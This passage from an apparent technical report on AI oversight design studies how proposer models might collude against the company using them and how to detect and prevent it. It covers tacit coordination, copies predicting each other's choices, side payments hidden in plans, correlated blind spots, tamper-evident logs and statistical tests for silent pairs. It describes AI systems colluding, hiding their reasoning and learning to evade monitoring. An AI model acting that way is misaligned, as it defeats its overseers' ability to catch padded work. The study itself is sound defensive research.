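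The unchanged arm matters because a model can act differently when it restarts from the same point. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses such reruns to trace agents' failures and reports how often a replay matches the original. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The agents' success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and some variation remained even when the models were set to their least random mode.

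*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) approximates the number of histories (runs) needed in each arm as 16 × sd²/gap², where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Smallest difference worth detecting | Histories per arm, sd of 20 points | Histories per arm, sd of 30 points |
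|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 64 | 144 |
| 20 points | 16 | 36 |
| 30 points | 8 | 16 |

The company has to count histories rather than jobs, because ten jobs from one history are not ten independent results. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes a pilot that pooled three models' reviews of the same code changes and found an apparently significant effect (p = 0.044). Grouping the reviews by code change raised the p-value to 0.19. Comparing arms within each history can reduce the number of histories needed, often by half or more. The company can use about 15 histories for the diagnostic arms and keep the larger samples for the full design.

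Before it sees any data, the company should decide what result would stop the launch. A reasonable rule is to compare the share of planted flaws that go unreported under the full design with the share among fresh proposers, and to launch only if the 95 per cent interval for the difference is entirely below 10 points. The margin should be smaller where a missed flaw would do more damage. If the interval is too wide to exclude 10 points, the company needs more histories, even if the average difference is close to zero. If any proposer mentions what a partner did before a reset, the reset has failed and the launch should stop, whatever the averages are.

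## Collusion that does not need repetition

Some researchers argue that capable models could collude on a single job with a partner they will never meet again. If so, rotation, anonymity and short memory might do little to stop them.

In the running example, A earns one point more from candour than from padding, whatever B does. This comparison assumes that B's choice stays the same when A's changes. It fails if B's choice depends on A's, or if both choices depend on something the two models share.

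### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

In 2022, Eric Drexler proposed using superhuman AI systems to check one another's answers, even if no single one was trustworthy. A common objection was that such systems would inevitably collude. He replied that whether they collude depends on conditions that developers control.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few | Many |
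| **Effect of a defector** | Partial collusion still works | One defector ruins it |
| **Likeness** | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| **Communication** | Free between any pair | Limited to a few channels |
| **Decisions** | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible |
| **Knowledge** | All know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge |

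Drexler argued that developers already have practical reasons to prefer the right-hand column. Several different proposers offer better alternatives, and varied critics catch more bad answers. Applying a fixed model to one problem after another, which he described as "a series of history-blind, single-move decisions", gives stable results.

That description fits a model that receives only the current job, but not a fixed model whose software also supplies notes from earlier jobs, like the agents in *Sticky Collusion*.

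The company meets some of Drexler's remaining conditions better than others. It benefits from the fact that a single honest critic is enough to expose a padded plan, but it uses only two models on each job. One reader who found Drexler convincing about large groups still expected two unconstrained players to become almost certain to collude as they approached superintelligence.

### Yudkowsky's reply

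Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, answered Drexler in the same discussion. He thought it hubris to expect that people could make 20 much smarter systems defect when all of them could do better by cooperating. Even in a single round, each system could simulate the others it might be facing and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

Yudkowsky described one AI that designs a machine and another that checks the design. The designer commits to sharing its gains with any checker that approves, and the checker verifies this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. In his simpler version, the designer hides the checker's share inside the design.

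The simpler version could work between proposers without any advanced reasoning. A's plan might reserve computing time for B, so that B benefits from the plan it is supposed to criticise. The company's software would then deliver the reward, and A would never need to meet B again. To prevent this, the company can have a program check for plans that give a proposer resources or future work, and reject them.

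*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains how very capable systems might strike deals without communicating. Some methods of reasoning are better than others, so all such systems would arrive at the same ones. Each could then predict the others from its own conclusions.

Prediction alone does not produce collusion, however. If A predicts that B will pad whatever A does, A still gains by being candid. To collude, A must believe that B will pad only if A does too. Two systems that share a method of reasoning could also reach different conclusions because their goals or information differ.

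Drexler asked for an explicit argument. He quoted fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had written in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions. Drexler thought that anyone dismissing a promising approach needed something close to a theorem.

Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that some set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, and that people might get relatively weak systems not to cooperate. But he doubted that weak systems could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thought they could, by helping people plan and build defences in advance.

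Neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky offered experimental evidence. Drexler showed that nobody had established that collusion was inevitable but, as another participant pointed out, a principal can't infer from this how likely collusion is in a particular system. Yudkowsky gave a reason why very capable systems would want to collude and sketched how they might do it, but he did not show that one system could learn enough about another's reasoning to rely on it. His concession about weaker systems also leaves room for using today's models to check one another.

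### When both proposers are copies

The same participant raised a more immediate problem. If A and B are copies of one model, each may reason that the other will make the same choice. A earns 3 points if both pad and 1 if both are candid, so A would prefer to pad.

Suppose A expects B to pad with probability x if A pads, and with probability y if A is candid. Padding earns A 3x points on average and candour earns 1 + 3y, so padding is better if

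x − y ≥ 1/3

For perfect copies that receive the same text, x is 1 and y is 0. For unrelated models, x equals y, and candour is better by one point.

A high rate of agreement is not enough to meet this condition. Two copies that each independently pad on 95 per cent of jobs will make the same choice about nine times in ten. But x and y are both 0.95, so A would still gain by being candid.

Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason this way. A's choice does not cause B's, so a model that considers only the effects of its choice will be candid even when the other model is a perfect copy. The participant who raised the problem wanted to build models that treat a copy as they would a stranger, but knew of no way to do so.

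Drexler replied that a principal should often treat several copies as one source of information. He also thought some restrictions would work even on copies. Copies can't coordinate on anything they have only just learned if they lack a communication channel, and they can't synchronize their actions without a shared clock. The principal can also rerun a copy many times from a saved point, which makes some deceptions risky.

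Hiding identities helps here too. If A assigns probability c to its partner being a perfect copy, and otherwise expects an unrelated model, then x − y equals c, and padding benefits A only if c is at least one third. A company that never pairs copies can say so in the prompt, though a model that recognises its own style in a partner's work may conclude otherwise.

The company can test for this kind of reasoning with fresh proposers. It gives them the same job twice, telling them once that the other plan comes from a copy and once that it comes from an unrelated model. If they pad more when told that it comes from a copy, they are treating copies differently, even without any history.

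### Cooperation between similar programs

Two programs can collude in a single round without being identical. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) analyses a game in which two players each submit a program to act for them. Before acting, each program receives a number that measures how different the two programs are. With one choice of settings, the payoffs match those of the running example.

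Each program pads only if the difference it receives is no greater than its threshold. The difference is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, which the game draws separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, so the difference never exceeds 1 and both programs always pad.

Suppose whoever submits program A lowers its threshold to make it candid more often. This also widens the gap between the programs, so B becomes candid more often too.

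| A's threshold | A is candid | B is candid | A earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 30% | 2.7 |

A loses whether it lowers or raises its threshold. Mutual padding is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, without memory or later punishment. Two programs that are always candid are also in equilibrium, as are two that share any threshold between 0 and 1.

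The company can weaken this arrangement by raising the reward for exposing padding. If exposure earns 5 points instead of 4, a program at the top threshold gains by lowering it slightly, so full collusion is no longer an equilibrium. Partial collusion remains possible, with each program padding up to two thirds of the time.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, some measure of difference between the programs makes that outcome an equilibrium. The players don't need to be patient, but the programs must receive credible information about how similarly they make the decision at hand. If the measure always gives them the same number, the only equilibria are those of the original game, which in the running example means mutual candour.

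Similarity can also help proposers settle on one equilibrium. In games like the running example, and under some conditions on how the difference between programs is measured, only one equilibrium payoff is best for the players, and it gives them equal amounts. Two proposers would then have little to bargain over.

It is less clear whether models would learn to cooperate in this way. When the researchers trained two small, randomly initialised neural networks in turn to respond to each other, the networks generally ended up defecting against each other. They cooperated partially when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents. Nobody seems to have shown that ordinary language model training produces the same disposition.

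The company should still avoid telling its proposers that they come from the same developer or share a system prompt. It should also be wary of training them only against copies of themselves, because a model can then learn that when it stays silent, its partner does too.

### Focal points

To coordinate without communicating, each proposer needs to know what the others will choose. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often solve this problem with a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. For example, when people can win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100.

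Language models also have focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier given to about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

In one version, the model simply picked an option. In another, it earned points only if it chose the same option as an unseen partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. The table gives results with the basic prompts for a group of three Llama models and a group of two Qwen models.

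| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agreed far more than people did when nobody had asked them to coordinate. On a question with five options, a score of 2.21 means two answers match 44 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for a score of 1.20. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better than the mixed group when they tried to match.

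More reasoning did not help. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose whatever came first in the list. When asked to choose among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. A person reading two plans might therefore miss the feature both models had settled on.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which two players divide discs on a board without communicating, and both lose points over any disc they assign differently. They paired models with recorded human choices. GPT-OSS-120B behaved much like a cooperative player that gives each disc to whoever is nearer. Pairs that included a model earned about 61 points in total across the games, compared with 51 for two people. By analogy, proposers might divide a company's jobs by speciality without discussing it.

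All of these games reward players for matching. In the running example, a proposer gains by deviating from a collusive arrangement, so a focal point could not sustain collusion on its own in a single round. But it could help proposers choose an arrangement that something else enforces. For instance, they might both add 20 per cent to their budgets because the company's template uses that figure as an example.

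Focal points are more dangerous if the company rewards agreement. Suppose it gives two reviewers 3 points each when their verdicts match and nothing when they differ. It is then an equilibrium, even in a single round, for both to approve everything, and "approve" may be the obvious choice. The company should instead reward reviewers for flaws it can confirm. It can also remove example figures from its templates and show each proposer lists in a different order, so that "choose the first one" no longer leads them to the same answer.

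### Shared mistakes

Two reviewers can also fail to notice the same padding. This looks like collusion to the company, although neither model has coordinated with the other or gained anything.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. It used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the first collection and 60 per cent in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given about 13 and 33 per cent.

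Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated reviewers would agree more often than chance. But a shared mistake costs the company just as much whether it comes from similar training or from a misleading plan.

Choosing models from different developers helped only a little. In the second collection, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with predicted agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

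Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They counted only agreement beyond what they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models' mistakes were more alike.

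Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. They caution that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish that it caused the higher marks.

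Forecasts are closer to the estimates in a migration plan. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78.

If n forecasts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. With r at 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.3. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent ones.

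The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from a different set of questions and the choice of questions affects the correlation. A surprising event, for example, makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives the company little reason to treat three matching cost estimates as three separate confirmations.

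Correlation also reduces the value of a second critic. Suppose each critic misses 20 per cent of flaws. The chance that both miss the same flaw is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

where r is now the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both critics miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% |
| 0.77 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 20% |

The correlation for plan reviews could be quite different from the one for forecasts, so the company has to measure it on its own jobs.

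### What a varied pool can repair

The company could start two fresh copies of one model for every job, hide their names and delete them afterwards. This would fully satisfy the rules on rotation and memory, because the copies would never meet again and would remember nothing. But they could still reason that their choices match, settle on the same focal points and miss the same flaws, so two approvals from them should count as little more than one.

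Replacing one copy with another developer's model makes the first problem less likely, because A has less reason to expect B's choice to match its own. It should also weaken shared focal points, judging by the mixed groups that Aharon and colleagues tested. It does less to prevent shared mistakes, which persist across developers and seem to increase as models improve. It also can't stop a plan from containing a payment to its reviewer.

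The company can choose the pair of critics with the fewest shared misses, instead of the two with the best individual scores. Suppose B misses 10 per cent of planted flaws, C misses 12 per cent and D misses 20 per cent. If B and C miss the same 9 per cent of flaws, while B and D have only 3 per cent in common, D is the better partner for B despite its weaker score.

Critics can also have different tasks. One might read the plan while another estimates what the job should cost from the bill of materials alone. A program that adds up the requested servers and compares the total with current use doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it can check only what someone has thought to program. A person should review a random sample of the plans that every model approved, because comparing the models can't reveal a flaw they all missed.

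The company's test plan discards the planted flaws that fresh proposers tend to overlook. It should keep those flaws in a second set and use that set to measure how many get past its models, programs and human reviewers combined.

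## Keeping the principal's records while the proposers forget

Suppose a person checking old plans finds that the company has paid for an unused server for eight months. She wants to know which model asked for it, which model reviewed the plan, and whether the same two have let other padding through. A company that has hidden names and wiped memories carelessly can't tell her. The label on the plan was valid for only one job, a program has rewritten the text, and the notes its author worked from are gone.

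The company can use these measures and still keep a complete record of every job, the principal's log, as long as no proposer can read it, because punishment depends on what the proposers know. Regulators have run spectrum auctions this way, keeping bidders' identities on file while hiding them from rivals. But information can leak from the log to the proposers, and a pool large enough to deter collusion leaves little evidence about any one pair.

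### What the log has to hold

| What to record for each job | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, and an identifier for the running copy | Telling A from A.1, and one copy of A from another |
| The label each proposer had | Linking the plan that rivals saw to its author |
| The full prompt | Checking whether a name, a score or a mention of future jobs slipped in |
| Memory and readable files at the start | Rerunning the job, and checking that a reset worked |
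| The plan, as written and as rewritten | Finding what the rewriting left out |
| Objections and the reasons for them | Counting who reported which flaws |
| The decision and the person who made it | Assigning responsibility |
| Costs and faults that appeared later | Finding padding that nobody reported |

The prompt and the starting memory are easy to leave out of the records, but without them the company can't tell what it means when an AI doesn't object. If B didn't object to the unused server, the company needs to know whether the server appeared in the version of the plan that B read.

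Idowu and colleagues would also record messages between agents with their times and routes, tool calls, and every read or write to stored memory. The memory records would show, for instance, if B opened an old file about A just before criticising A's plan.

The models' written reasoning belongs in the log too. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases of AI incidents usually lack this reasoning, although it can show why an agent went wrong. In *Sticky Collusion*, after the reward had stopped, a Gemini agent considering whether to accept unchecked work wrote, "Past experience shows strict adherence led to failure". This suggests a habit learned from feedback. Fear of punishment would be a more likely explanation if the agent had mentioned what its partner might do next.

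The company should not score its proposers on this reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide their intentions.

Records of prompts and settings also help when several things change at once. Ezell and colleagues report that an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. If a company changes its brief, its plan template and a model version in the same week, and reviews then become milder, it can use the records to rerun old jobs with one change at a time.

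The software that runs the proposers should write the log, so that proposers cannot delete entries or leave messages in them. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, which makes later tampering detectable. According to *Operational Identity* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian have proposed a tamper-evident record of this general kind that links technical events to an organisation's governance records.

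### Identifiers for individual agents

A model's name is not specific enough for this log, because two copies of B may work on different jobs on the same day, and only one of them may have read a stray note about A. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends giving each running copy a persistent identifier and keeping a record of messages, actions and intermediate results so that an investigator can reconstruct a failure.

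*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could link an agent to any helpers it creates. If A starts a second agent to read B's plan, the company can use that link to attribute the second agent's silence to A. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that logs name both the person who authorised an action and the agent copy that performed it, because many current systems record an agent's request as if the user had made it.

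Some of this work conflicts with anonymity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that parties could demand an agent's identifier before dealing with it. If proposers did this, B would learn the name the company is trying to hide. The company can avoid this by checking each identifier itself when a plan arrives and passing the plan on with only its label for the job. The paper also warns that leaked activity records could help attackers choose targets. Colluding proposers could likewise use a leak to choose whom to punish.

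Even perfect identifiers don't settle who is responsible for collusion. If A and B each ignored the other's padding, neither one's silence alone caused the result. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would give every AI identity a human owner who is genuinely accountable for it, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning responsibility to roles in advance. At the company, the accountable person could be the manager who approves migration plans.

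These proposals are largely untested. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity and logging frameworks for agents as early-stage and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

### Who can open the key

The company can split the key that matches labels to models into two parts. The first links each job's labels to permanent codes, such as M4, and the second links those codes to model names. An analyst can use the first part to count how often M4 and M7 ignore each other's padding without knowing which models they are.

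Someone outside the team that runs the proposers should hold the second part. Idowu and colleagues argue that a team that tunes agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion, and the same reasoning applies to the key. That team may not want to investigate the pair with the best scores. The manager who chooses between plans shouldn't have the key either, because a preference for one model could affect the choice, and the proposers might notice the pattern.

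The key holder could open the second part for a particular job or pair when:

- a plan has caused damage
- a pair has crossed a statistical threshold that the company set beforehand
- an authority has lawfully demanded the record
- a random audit has selected the job.

The log should record each opening, the reason for it and the name of the person who requested it. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits because agents may otherwise behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

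### How the log can leak back

The log can leak to the proposers most directly through a search tool. Proposer A may need to search company documents to find out which servers already exist. If the tool also covers the log, a search for "database migration" could return B's objections to A's last plan. Telling the proposers not to look is weak protection, so the company should keep the log, its backups and any reports based on it where the proposers' accounts have no access. To detect leaks, it can then put an invented phrase in the log and have a program check for that phrase in everything the proposers receive.

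Summaries are harder to control because people pass them on for good reasons. A manager might ask an assistant model what went wrong last quarter and paste its answer, "Reviewers caught three oversized test servers in March", into the next brief. Every proposer would then learn that someone had spoken up, even though the summary names nobody.

In *Sticky Collusion*, GPT-6-Luna pairs that had lost only their private reflections still colluded in most episodes after the reward stopped. Pairs that also lost the reasons they had given with their verdicts colluded in only 3 per cent. A manager's summary would contain less than those reasons did, but the company can't assume that a few retained sentences are harmless.

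Fine-tuning on past jobs can put information from the log into the models' weights, which a reset does not clear. A training set in date order, with the authors' names restored, could teach B how A writes and how often A reports padding. The company should train on separate jobs in shuffled order, use the rewritten plans, and leave out cases that its collusion checks flagged. To teach the models about a flaw from a flagged case, it can write a new example.

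Flagged cases are also dangerous because they show proposers what the checks look for. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to avoid the patterns that bring penalties while continuing to collude, particularly if they can read their own logs or infer the monitoring rules over repeated interactions. Short memory helps the company because a proposer that doesn't remember last week's audit can't work out what triggered it.

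The company's reactions can also reveal what the log contains. Suppose A exposes B on Monday, and by Wednesday every brief includes the line "Justify each spare server". A proposer that remembers Monday's brief can guess that someone reported a spare server. The company can instead save such changes and introduce them together, for every proposer, on dates fixed in advance. It can't wait if a plan threatens real damage, so some reactions will remain visible to proposers that keep any memory.

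### Finding a pair that stays silent

With a complete log, the company can look for pairs of proposers that too often fail to report each other's padding. Suppose it adds an unneeded server to the copy of each plan that the rival reviews, and counts a joint silence when neither proposer reports the server added to the other's plan. A pool of six proposers contains 15 pairs, so 600 jobs give each pair about 40 jobs.

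If honest proposers are jointly silent on one job in ten, a pair should have 4 joint silences, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 1.9

A pair with 12 is more than four standard deviations above what the company expects.

That is strong evidence, though weaker than it sounds. A normal curve puts the chance of a result this high at about 1 in 80,000, but small counts do not follow that curve closely. The exact chance for one honest pair is about 1 in 2,600. Because the company is checking 15 pairs, the chance that at least one honest pair reaches 12 is about 1 in 175.

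Random assignment makes the comparison fair by spreading hard jobs across all pairs. If a manager always gave A and B the hardest jobs, they might miss more padding because it was harder to find. The log should record the draw so that an auditor can confirm that nobody chose the pairs by hand.

The draw also gives every model many partners, so the company can tell a careless reviewer from a colluding pair. Suppose A misses half of the planted servers with its other partners and B misses 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, A and B should both miss the server in 20 per cent of their jobs together, or 8 out of 40. Twelve joint misses would then be only 1.6 standard deviations above the expected number, and the company should worry more about A's competence than about a deal with B.

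A larger pool spreads the same 600 jobs over many more pairs. In the table, honest pairs are assumed to be jointly silent on 10 per cent of jobs, and the company accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any pair. The last column gives the chance of catching a colluding pair that is jointly silent on 30 per cent of its jobs.

| Models | Pairs | Jobs per pair | Joint silences needed to flag a pair | Chance of catching the colluding pair |
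|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 40 | 11 | 69% |
| 10 | 45 | About 13 | 6 | 17% |
| 21 | 210 | About 3 | No number is enough | 0% |

With 21 models, a pair's silence on all three of its jobs would be weak evidence of collusion. An honest pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying silent on all three, so even if every pair were honest, at least one of the 210 would do so in about one in five rounds of 600 jobs. The company would need 8,400 jobs to give each pair 40. With a pool size that could deter a very patient proposer, the company would therefore be almost unable to identify a particular colluding pair.

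The company can still detect collusion across the whole pool from the total number of joint silences, which doesn't depend on the number of models. Comparing pairs would miss it, since every pair would look equally bad. Honest proposers should produce about 60 joint silences in 600 jobs, and if every pair were silent on 30 per cent of its jobs, the total would be about 180.

### Shared blind spots and developer groups

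Two honest models can also both stay silent because training left them with the same blind spot. Idowu and colleagues regard distinguishing coordination from this kind of correlation as the basic difficulty in monitoring AI agents. Suppose A and B each miss 32 per cent of planted servers, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. Without colluding, they would both be silent in about 6.7 of 40 jobs on average, and 12 joint silences would be only 2.2 standard deviations above that.

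The company can use the log to check this by giving the same 40 jobs to fresh copies of A and B, without the originals' memory. If both copies are silent on about 12 jobs, A and B probably share a blind spot. If both are silent on only about 4, something in the originals' history is responsible, and the company can plant a breach to find out whether punishment plays a part. The company can make this comparison only if it kept the prompts and starting memories as well as the plans and objections.

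When individual pairs have too few jobs, the company can group the pairs by developer or model family. Suppose its 21 models come from three developers, with seven models each. Each developer has 21 pairs of its own models, which together account for about 60 of the 600 jobs.

An honest group should average 6 joint silences in 60 jobs, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If all the pairs in one developer's group were silent on 30 per cent of their jobs, the group would have about 18, more than five standard deviations above that average. But a single pair that was silent on every job would add only 2 or 3 joint silences, which the company could easily mistake for chance.

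Grouping therefore works for habits that a whole family shares but poorly for a deal between two models. It is also especially sensitive to shared blind spots, so the company again needs results from fresh copies. It should choose the groups before looking at the data, because if it tries enough ways of sorting 21 models, one grouping will look suspicious by chance.

If a group looks suspicious, the company can gather evidence by running a few dozen extra trials for each suspect pair on copies of its systems, starting from the memories in the log. Pairing the group's members more often on real jobs could also provide evidence, but it would restore the repeated contact that rotation removed.

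### What the law requires

The three articles on keeping logs in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes, and let both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, monitor how it works.

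Article 19 covers the logs that providers keep. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed all three articles.

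| High-risk systems | Earlier date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is covered by the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The law firm Cooley also lists credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas.

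Planning an ordinary database migration isn't on that list, so the company probably wouldn't have to keep logs under these articles. It could have to if it used the same pool to decide which job applicants to interview or to control part of an electricity network.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 requires that a model can read its own logs, so hiding the log from the proposers is compatible with both. A reset is compatible too if the company copies the memory into the log first. But Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. A company with a high-risk system therefore can't always wait until the next scheduled change to react.

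The technical standards that would spell out these duties are not yet finished. *EU AI Act* (VDE, 2025), from the German electrical engineering association, describes drafts that cover errors, recovery steps, times and component identifiers, and set rules on who may read, write or delete a log. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comment.

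A log that met such standards could still miss important information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The company would therefore also need to record which objections the manager saw before approving a plan and whether she overrode any.

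The legal minimum may also be too short for detecting collusion. At 20 jobs a week, 600 jobs take 30 weeks, so a company that deleted everything after six months would never have the full set. Keeping every prompt for years is also a problem, because prompts can contain personal data. The company can delete the full text when the law or its own policy requires it and keep a small table of dates, model codes, planted flaws and silences. That table is enough to count joint silences, but once the prompts and memories are gone, the company can't rerun the jobs to find out why the proposers were silent.

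## What the design costs in performance

Keeping a log requires little more than storage, but wiping proposers' memories, hiding their identities and rotating them may lead to worse plans. A proposer has to relearn whatever was wiped from its memory, and a larger pool usually contains weaker models. Models that rarely work together may also cooperate less well on the legitimate parts of a job, and an anonymous model gains nothing from a good reputation. Some of these losses are much larger than others, and the company can avoid part of each.

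### Starting each job without notes

Suppose A spends half of Monday's job discovering that the customer database rejects imports above a certain size. If the company then wipes A's memory, A has to rediscover the limit on Tuesday, or it writes a plan that fails. Luo and colleagues object to cutting agents' history because agents need that history to remain useful over a long interaction, but they don't quantify the loss.

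*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information, many of which other agents held. Asking for a piece and sending one were both free, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue.

In one version, the researchers hid each agent's earlier private thoughts, the other agents' earnings and the public system messages. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 per cent fewer tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about the same number, and the other six models completed between 3.5 and 114 per cent more. GPT-4.1-mini had the largest percentage gain, but it only went from 12 tasks to 25, and perfect play would have completed about 204.

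This is weak evidence that forgetting is harmless. The researchers removed three things at once, and some models may have improved because they could no longer compare their earnings with everyone else's. The agents also lost only part of their memory, and each run was a single job, whereas the company wipes memory between jobs.

The company can measure the loss on its own jobs by running each one three times. In the first run the proposers keep their notes, in the second they have only the company's description of its systems, and in the third they have neither. The gap between the first two runs is the performance lost to a reset, because the company can always supply the description. If the description is missing something useful, such as the import limit, the company can add it.

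The cost also depends on how often resets happen. If a proposer needs an hour to learn the company's systems, a reset before every job takes up a third of its working time when jobs last two hours, but only about 2 per cent when they last forty. However, a forty-hour job with many separate decisions gives the proposers time to reward and punish one another before the reset. On long jobs the company therefore has to choose between losing knowledge and leaving room for collusion, while on short ones a good description may remove most of the problem.

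### The weaker models in the pool

Suppose the six models in the company's pool write a workable plan on 90, 88, 85, 80, 76 and 70 per cent of jobs. The best two average 89 per cent and the whole pool averages 81.5 per cent. If the company picked one of its two plans at random for each job, drawing from all six models instead of always using the best two would lower its success rate by 7.5 percentage points.

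The loss is smaller if the company can tell which plan will work, because then only one of the two plans has to work. The table shows how often at least one would, first if the models fail independently and then if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the discount factor that collusion requires when the models recognise one another, only the victim punishes, and every job counts.

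| Models kept | Average success | At least one workable plan, independent failures | At least one workable plan, correlated failures | Threshold for collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2 | 89.0% | 98.8% | 93.9% | 0.33 |
| Best 3 | 87.7% | 98.5% | 93.2% | 0.60 |
| Best 4 | 85.8% | 98.0% | 92.1% | 0.75 |
| Best 5 | 83.8% | 97.4% | 90.9% | 0.83 |
| All 6 | 81.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% | 0.88 |

The first additions to the pool raise the threshold most for each point of average success lost. A third model raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.60 and lowers average success by 1.3 points, while a sixth raises it only from 0.83 to 0.88 and lowers success by 2.3 points. A company with this pool should probably stop at three or four models unless its proposers are very patient.

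Dropping the weakest models also works better than keeping them and using them less often. If the company gave half its jobs to the best two and drew the rest at random from all six, average success would be about 85 per cent, slightly below that of the four-model pool. The best two would also work together on more than half of all jobs, and their threshold would be only 0.48.

The company can identify the workable plan only if the proposers point out each other's flaws. If the best two collude, the company may have to choose without knowing which plan works, and then it gets a workable plan 89 per cent of the time. If it used all six models and their honest criticism always identified the better plan, it would get a workable plan 96.7 per cent of the time with independent failures, but only 89.6 per cent with correlated ones. Honest criticism can therefore more than make up for using weaker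 models, but correlated failures remove most of the gain.

### Whether mixing models makes up for it

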